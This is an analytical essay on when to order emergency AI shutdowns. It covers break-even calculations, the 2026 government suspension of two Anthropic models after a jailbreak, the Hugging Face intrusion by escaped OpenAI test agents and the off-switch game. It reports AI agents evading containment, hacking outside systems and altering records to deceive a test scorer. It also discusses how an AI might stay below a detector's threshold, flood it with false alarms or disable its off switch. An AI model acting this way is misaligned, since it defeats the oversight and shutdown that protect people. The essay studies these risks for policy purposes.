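The sensitive detector is better if people keep trusting it despite its false alarms, because a missed catastrophe does much more harm than an unnecessary outage. But if the false alarms make people so slow to obey that shutdowns work half as often, the strict detector is better. A second check after each alarm might combine the advantages of both, though waiting for more evidence gives a real attacker more time.

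### What lost trust costs

A shutdown order works only if people carry it out. After several false alarms, a data-centre operator might consult a lawyer before shutting down, or a government might exempt so many customers that the AI could keep running on their machines. Each false alarm could make the next shutdown less likely to work, and C should include that loss.

Suppose one false alarm makes shutdowns 5% less effective for a year, so that e falls from 0.2 to 0.19. The policy prevents an expected $5.8 trillion a year, so the lost trust costs $0.29 trillion, which is more than the outage itself. C rises to $0.51 trillion and the threshold to about 1 in 3,100. If the effect lasts for five years, the threshold rises to about 1 in 960, and an alarm that is right 1 time in 1,000 no longer quite justifies a shutdown. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a modest loss of trust can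 change the decision if it lasts.

California's experience gives some support to the idea that people tolerate power shutoffs that are rare, small and announced in advance. Public criticism of the 2019 shutoffs led the CPUC to investigate them. In 2025 rural residents complained about days of blackouts they had not expected, LAist reports. By contrast, the city of Mill Valley, which had not had a shutoff since 2019, supported the one in July 2026 and praised the timely warnings, though this praise is weak evidence because PG&E itself reported it. An emergency cloud outage could be rare and might be small, but announcing it in advance would also warn the AI.

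### Where the comparison fails

California has had enough fires for utilities to learn from them. According to *Beneath the smoke*, a study of the 2025 Los Angeles fires, power lines caused six of California's 20 most destructive wildfires between 2016 and 2020. PG&E trained its models on about 500,000 power failures and ten years of weather, and can compare each forecast with the actual wind. No similar record supports the 99% and 1% figures in the AI example. Engineers could measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary days, but they could test the other figure only on simulated attacks, which may be nothing like a real one.

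Wind also doesn't adapt to PG&E's threshold of 19 miles per hour, so the regulator can safely make utilities explain their shutoff criteria in public. An AI that learned the threshold for a cloud shutdown could keep its behaviour just below it, and a detector that caught 99% of simulated attacks might then miss nearly all the real ones. The AI could also set off false alarms on purpose until people stopped responding to them.

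## Eighteen days without two AI models: the US order to Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models, and Anthropic, which made them, switched them off for everyone. Officials feared that hackers or foreign spies would misuse the models, and nobody suggested that the models were about to act on their own. The episode therefore shows how a government behaved when it disagreed with a company about an AI danger and had to decide within a day, but not whether an outage would stop a rogue AI.

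### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which were to use it to defend computer systems.

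On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

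The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why this was necessary, but cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from the intelligence services of hostile militaries.

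The next day David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave a fuller explanation: the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks rejected Amodei's view that the problem was minor, arguing that only the safeguards separated the public from what he considered a cyberweapon. The administration may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

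Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, almost no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

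The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's launch. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic had said openly that no company could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

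### How an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but it covered foreigners living in the United States and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply at once only by disabling both models for everyone.

The same thing could happen in a cloud outage if a government ordered a provider to cut off one suspect customer and the provider couldn't tell which machines that customer was using. On 12 June Anthropic had no equivalent of the switches that keep California's power shutoffs small, but a nationality check prepared in advance might have kept most American users online.

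According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order was also broader than the regulation it relied on. The regulation covers military-intelligence users from a specific list of countries, including Russia and China, but the order restricted people from every foreign country. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using the models counts as an export, since users receive answers but never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a rival might train its own model on the answers and so copy some of Fable's abilities.

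Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. The government restored their access to Mythos on 26 June, two weeks after the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that even a much narrower restriction, on the weights alone, might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An internet shutdown would similarly hamper responders, as Vermeer warned.

### What users lost

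The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). That doesn't tell us whether the loss affected any patients. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, lost access while it was evaluating the two models, so a measure meant to improve safety interrupted safety testing. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt the people who defend computers against attack, for whom Mythos was intended.

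The strongest complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company with developers in Canada, which sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company could never regain the competitive ground it lost during the suspension. However, a company asking a court for urgent help has good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, and Legion's competitors had lost the same two models.

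The order left the rest of Anthropic's models available, including Claude Opus 4.8, and other companies' models stayed available too. Most users therefore lost only the difference in value between Fable and the next best model, which is much smaller than Fable's full value. Fable had also been public for only three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it. A hospital that loses its records in a cloud outage has no comparable substitute.

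The financial cost of the order is uncertain. The best available evidence is a forecast, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compares expectations before and after the order. Its central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, mainly because the company's fast-growing coding product ran on older models. The order mainly lowered the estimated chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by late May 2027, from about 88% to 78%. But Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

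Anthropic lost at most roughly $4.6 billion in sales, which is all the revenue it would have earned in 18 days at the rate forecast for the following May. That is about 2% of the $0.22 trillion cost of a week without the cloud, and the actual loss was presumably far smaller. The estimate excludes customers' losses, but most customers could use another model.

Some of the harm may come later. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the government might take similar action again. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and pointed out that others can unplug infrastructure they control. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that controls this strict encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. That could also make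 a future shutdown less effective, because an American order would reach fewer of the machines that run advanced AI.

### What the shutdown achieved

After the order, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. Amazon's report included several software vulnerabilities and one piece of code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The same vulnerabilities could be found by three less capable models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

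Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. The government has offered less detail. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department.

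If Anthropic is right, the shutdown's effectiveness against this technique was close to zero, because anyone who lost Fable could have put the same request to another model. Effectiveness matters a great deal in the break-even formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the shutdown cost everyone $0.5 billion in total. The table shows the minimum probability of an attack that would have made the shutdown worth that cost, using two losses from earlier: the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike outage, and three months of partial blackouts in the US and EU.

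| Size of the attack | If the shutdown halves the chance of it | If the shutdown lowers the chance by 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.4 billion | 1 in 5 | never worthwhile |
| $2.26 trillion | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 230 |

Amazon's technique worked equally well on Haiku 4.5, so it was unlikely to cause blackouts that attackers could not already have caused. This weakens the case for the order based on the bottom row, where even a weak measure is worth taking against a small chance of a disaster. The order makes much more sense if officials feared that the technique was a first step towards unlocking everything Mythos could do. Anthropic says it was not, and that as of 30 June no one had found a jailbreak of Fable that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities.

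The most concrete gain was a better safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trained a new one that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

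Even with a 99% block rate, someone who keeps trying can get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The extra refusals continued after the models returned. If attackers can get the same help from other models, users are putting up with those refusals for very little extra safety.

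Anthropic also did not need to switch Fable off to train a classifier. The best argument for giving the shutdown some credit is that it put pressure on the company. Amodei had reportedly refused to fix the jailbreak on Friday, and two weeks later Anthropic had fixed it. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. It might have done some of this anyway, since it was already working with the government and regularly updates its safeguards.

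### The decision as it looked on 12 June

Officials did not have the results of Anthropic's later tests when they issued the order. They knew that Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as dangerous, that a company with a financial stake in Anthropic had reported a way around the safeguards, and that Amodei would not pause the service while they investigated. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the order was "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

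Officials may also have had reasons they could not publish. saanyaojha's *The AI Kill Switch* discusses a report that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into almost all of a classified computer environment within hours. As the newsletter points out, this was probably a controlled test, and it is unclear how much access or human help the model had. Even so, such a result would explain why officials took any weakness in Fable's safeguards so seriously.

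Anthropic's defence was also awkward. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that the company had called its model too powerful to release, then released it, then said that what the jailbreak revealed was widely available elsewhere. These claims could all be true, since the jailbreak might have exposed only a small and ordinary part of what the model can do, but officials had only a few hours to decide whether to believe that. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks that there was no real jailbreak and that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when the government asked.

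Critics reply that almost any model would fail the standard the government applied. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need patching and that this is not a national security crisis. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a reason to worry about Mythos's full abilities, but Amazon's report described something that less capable models could also do.

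An earlier political dispute makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the order could have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security concern.

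A pause of a day or two was easy to defend, since it would have done little harm and the jailbreak might have been serious. It would also have given officials time to try Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5, as Anthropic had suggested on the first evening. The case for the other two weeks is much weaker, unless the government had evidence that it has not disclosed.

### Getting the models back

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and did not say what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. Sacks said publicly that a fix for the jailbreak would be enough. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the talks grew to include the NSA, the Treasury and the White House science office, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

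On 18 June, FutureSearch's central estimate for Fable's return was 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027. Businesses had to decide whether to wait or rebuild their software around another model without knowing whether the outage would last two weeks or seven months. That uncertainty makes even a short outage more disruptive.

The models returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Fable stayed off. In the letter approving this, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next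 day. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

So the two sides worked out the conditions for restoring service only after it was off. This case was comparatively easy because Anthropic controlled both models and cooperated, although cutting off Fable's users still took more than four hours from the letter's arrival. Engineers could also check the repair by running Amazon's prompts again and counting how many the classifier blocked. They might have no such test after a shutdown aimed at a hidden, uncooperative AI.

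In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes settling the procedure in advance. A new agency would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, a more serious one would require limits on who could use the model, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would first spend up to 72 hours checking the specific claim. It could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published or filed a written decision within 30 days.

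The June shutdown lasted less than 30 days, so the main benefit would have come from the first 72 hours, when the agency could have compared Fable with other models and chosen a milder remedy. The automatic expiry would also need an exception for a suspected rogue AI. Otherwise, a missed deadline could put the machines back online before anyone knew whether the AI was still running on them.

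## Acting before the facts are known: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and for a week after the attack ended nobody knew whose agents they were. By contrast, when US officials ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June, they knew which models worried them. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack and had lost track of what they were doing.

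The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world. But the intrusion shows how long it can take people to notice an attack by AI, find its source and start shutting systems down.

### Nine days from break-in to explanation

In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without direct internet access and turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

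| Date | The agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Agents use a shared internal service to leave one another messages | An alert leads staff to the test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the service | Staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | Unaware |
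| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face, then run their own commands on its machines | Unaware |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access, and the attack ends | Unaware |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data is safe |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert arrives, and staff start stopping the tests |
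| 20 July | Hugging Face says it has already cancelled passwords that OpenAI found | Realises that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | | Announces this publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and did not know which model was behind it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 58 hours after they first extracted data. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack, but staff did not treat the alerts as urgent or connect them in time. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend.

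OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. By then it had also contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

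The scale of the attack took longer to establish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) more than six weeks after the attack ended. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR does not know why they ended, so the attack may have slowed for reasons unrelated to any attempt to stop it.

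### Two earlier warnings

Nobody could have weighed a shutdown in time to stop the attack itself. OpenAI could have stopped the agents between 11 and 13 July but didn't know about the attack, while Hugging Face could only defend its own machines. By the time OpenAI received its alert on 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nearly six days, so a shutdown could not have prevented it.

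OpenAI had two warnings before the attack. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the test and saw that agents were leaving one another messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. They considered stopping the test but decided it was unnecessary.

The break-even formula gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence needed to be. Suppose that stopping the test would have cost $100,000 and had a one-in-five chance of preventing the later attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes experts who estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate cost $4 million to $15 million. Setting L at $10 million, within that range, gives a threshold of 1 in 20. Including Hugging Face's losses would lower the threshold. The $100,000 and the one-in-five chance are guesses, but stopping a research test costs so much less than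 shutting down the cloud that even modest harm can justify it.

The other warning came on 5 July, when staff investigated the crash and found that agents had taken control of the service. This time staff took the service offline, kept a copy of its contents, closed the routes they had found and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July.

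The July outage was too short because staff fixed the flaw without understanding what the agents were doing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. In hindsight, it accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Delay also mattered after the alert on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords and other stored secrets, took full control of one of OpenAI's machines and created an administrator account.

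### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI shut down its research systems in stages:

- On 19 and 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym tests, blocked new ones and at first cut off all outbound network access for research of this kind.
- By 23 July it had shut down all the work it knew of that used the family of experimental models behind most of the attack.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main experimental model and of models derived from it.
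- On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found later.

OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alert to find and stop the last of these models, even though they were on its own systems. A government trying to find copies of a hostile AI on other people's machines would probably need longer.

None of this resembled a cloud outage. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, and a version of that model with fewer safeguards had also taken part, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

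OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a later, longer pause on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

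OpenAI says that its tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how much the pause cost. The estimate of $4 million to $15 million covers only the investigation. If the pause cost $1 billion, which is a guess, that would be less than 0.5% of the $220 billion cost of a week without the cloud. Companies can evidently afford such pauses even when the timing is bad for business. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, while both it and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

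To detect attacks earlier, OpenAI now monitors more of its agents' reasoning and actions, which it estimates takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked the system against an attack it already understood. An alert would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. The company's rule that an alert left unresolved for 30 minutes leads to a pause may therefore matter as much as the monitoring.

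### A simulated crisis with no known attacker

Smith and colleagues examined the same problem a year earlier, and on a much larger scale, in a RAND exercise. They ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour run, the participants played the president's advisers and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

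In the opening round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Nobody knows what the agents are trying to achieve.

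What participants wanted to do in the opening round depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, ideally including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spreads |

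These responses conflict. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help shut down networks. A wrong guess could also make the real problem worse, because by preparing for war the government would lose the partner it needed most against a rogue AI.

Participants did find some "no-regret" options, measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of important infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Hugging Face's response in July was of this kind, because the company could cut off access and replace its passwords without knowing who was attacking. Shutting down the whole cloud would not qualify, because it would be a costly mistake if the attacker were a foreign government.

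In every run, participants wanted to shut down systems that the attackers might have infected, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a large coordinated shutdown was possible or what its side effects would be. In the formula's terms, they were unsure of p, e and C. They still leaned towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive, because they were uncertain about further attacks.

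The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what they would do. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured a shutdown, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs. Participants also learned the correct answer after a week, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI needed nine days from the break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible, even though it already had many of the records.

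### Act now or wait for proof?

In the earlier calculations, waiting meant leaving the AI alone permanently. A government could instead investigate first and shut down the cloud only if it finds the danger is real. Let g be the chance that a dangerous AI acts before the investigation ends. Suppose for now that the investigation always gives the right answer and costs nothing.

Shutting down immediately has the same expected cost as before:

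C + p × (1 − e) × L.

If the government investigates first and there is no danger, it pays nothing. If there is a danger, the AI acts first with probability g and the loss is L. Otherwise the government orders the outage, which may still fail. The expected cost is

p × [g × L + (1 − g) × (C + (1 − e) × L)].

Comparing the two, investigating first is better when

p × g × e × L < C × [1 − p × (1 − g)].

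When p is small, the bracket on the right is very close to 1, so the rule is roughly

p × g × e × L < C.

The left side is the expected harm from giving the AI more time, and the right side is the cost of an outage that may be unnecessary. In the running example, p is 1 in 1,000, e × L is $1,600 trillion and C is $0.22 trillion, so the limit on g is 0.22 / 1.6, or about 14%. If the AI has a 5% chance of acting first, investigating has an expected cost of about $6.48 trillion, compared with $6.62 trillion for shutting down at once. If the chance is 50%, investigating costs $7.20 trillion, so shutting down at once is better.

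The table converts the limit on g into time, on the assumption that a dangerous AI is equally likely to act at any moment and would take a week on average to do so.

| Probability that the danger is real | Highest acceptable g | Longest worthwhile investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5,000 | 69% | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 2.3 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 0.12% | 12 minutes |

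The stronger the initial evidence, the less time it makes sense to spend confirming it. The Hugging Face break-in was explained nine days after it happened. In this example, an investigation that long would give the AI a 72% chance of acting before it ended. Waiting nine days would make sense only if p were below about 1 in 5,300, which is barely above the 1 in 7,000 at which an outage becomes worthwhile.

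The rule also assumes that a later shutdown would work as well as an immediate one, which is doubtful because an AI could use the time to spread. In July the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. With p at 1 in 1,000, a fall in e from 0.20 to 0.17 during the investigation would make waiting the worse choice, even if the AI could not cause the catastrophe in the meantime.

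### How much is the answer worth?

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to save by learning something before deciding. If the government could find out instantly whether the danger was real, it would order an outage only when one was needed. With p at 1 in 1,000, knowing the answer would lower the expected cost from $6.62 trillion to $6.40 trillion, so it would be worth about $0.22 trillion.

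That is almost exactly C, the cost of the outage. The answer is not worth more, even though the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion, because the government can already shut down without the answer. Knowing the answer can only save an unnecessary outage. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the government would not order an outage without the answer, which is useful because it might reveal a danger. The answer is then worth about $16 billion. In this model, knowing whether the danger is real is never worth more than C.

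A partial answer can be worth nearly as much as a complete one. Suppose that officials facing an attack like the one in RAND's exercise think there is a 10% chance that a rogue AI is responsible, and a 1% chance that such an AI would go on to kill everyone, so that p is 1 in 1,000. Identifying the attacker would let them avoid the outage in the nine cases out of ten where it was someone else, though it would not show whether a rogue AI was that dangerous. This would be worth about $0.2 trillion, or 90% of the value of a complete answer. Officials should wait to identify the attacker if the AI has less than about a 12% chance of acting first.

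The Hugging Face case supports the RAND participants' wish for faster ways to trace an attack, and suggests that some improvements would need no new technology. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had the agents' files, but the two companies did not combine their evidence until 20 July. With an arrangement to share such records within hours, they might have identified the attacker sooner.

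The evidence also has to be genuine. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work, mainly to deceive the software that scored the test. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to change those logs, so logs that show nothing wrong might be weak evidence that it was harmless.

### Why the two mistakes are different

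A government that shuts down the cloud because of a false alarm can discover the mistake and restore service, but if it waits and the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Both choices have what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, but waiting preserves the option of a shutdown only until the AI acts.

This makes it possible to shut down first and investigate afterwards. On the middle estimate, a day without the cloud costs $0.032 trillion, about a seventh as much as a week. Suppose that investigators need one day to find the answer. With p at 1 in 1,000, the three choices compare as follows:

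| Choice | Expected cost, in trillions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Shut down for the full week | 6.62 |
| Shut down for a day, then continue only if the danger is real | 6.43 |
| Investigate for a day with the cloud on | 6.40, plus 0.016 for each percentage point of g |

Investigating with the cloud on is now the best choice only if g is below 2%, rather than 14%. The option of a short, reversible outage therefore greatly strengthens the case for acting before the facts are known. It does not justify an outage for every alarm, because at a probability of 1 in 100,000, investigating with the cloud on is better than shutting down for a day, however large g is.

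The comparison favours the short outage too much if investigators need the cloud for their work. If losing it doubled the time they needed, the outage would last two days, and the limit on g would rise to about 4%. They would also need enough evidence to justify restarting. They might gather it within a day if the alert were mistaken, but it could be much harder to get if the AI were hiding, as Gruetzemacher's examples of dormant copies show.

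An outage is not completely reversible either. Restoring the cloud would not bring back a patient who died because doctors could not see her records. The damage from some attacks can also be partly reversed. Hugging Face replaced its passwords, rebuilt the affected machines and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. The difference in reversibility is greatest when the feared outcome is extinction and the outage is short. It is much smaller when a month-long outage might prevent an attack whose damage people could repair.

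### Deciding in advance when to stop waiting

Officials could also go wrong by postponing the decision one day at a time. Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000 and a dangerous AI has a 13% chance of acting on any given day. If investigators expect the answer tomorrow, waiting looks slightly better than a week's outage, because 13% is below the limit of 14%. But if they repeat that forecast every morning for a week, a dangerous AI has a 62% chance of acting in that time. A quiet week would lower p only to about 1 in 2,650, still well above the break-even probability.

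OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a deadline so that a test is paused when there is doubt, rather than left running as it was on 27 June. The company is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody answered the alert.

A 30-minute deadline for the whole cloud would be reckless unless alerts were very reliable, because even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms. A government could set a longer deadline and start with the no-regret measures while it investigates. RAND's participants wanted a detailed plan before any crisis. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the July incident, is an attempt to settle some of these questions in law.

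## An AI that anticipates the shutdown: the off-switch game

In the break-even formula, the danger is fixed, but a capable AI could learn how readily people would switch it off and plan accordingly. A shutdown policy might therefore change the chance of an attack as well as the response to one. Whether this effect helps or hurts people depends on the AI's goals. The best-known model starts with the most favourable case, an AI that is trying to help.

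### How the game works

*The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) models a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The action is worth U to the human, and U can be negative. The robot moves first. It can go ahead without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off.

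| The robot's move | The human presses the switch | The human does not press it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts without asking | U | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff because the robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. Only the human knows U, so the robot has to estimate it.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore waits and does not disable the off switch.

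Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage comes from the value of the information the robot gains from the human's decision.

### What the result depends on

A robot that is confident its action is good has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human chooses wrongly a fraction m of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12m and acting immediately is worth 4, so the robot waits as long as the human errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it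 waits only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain the action is good will override any human who might be wrong.

This matters for a cloud shutdown because most alarms may be false. Even if the alarm was false, a helpful AI that shared the government's doubts about its safety would accept the outage for the same reason the government ordered the outage, while one that was sure it was harmless would regard the order as a mistake.

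Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

Later work generalises the game and finds more ways for the result to fail. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, which gives even a helpful AI new reasons to disable the switch. For example, it might know that its plan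 is safe but be unable to show this to the human.

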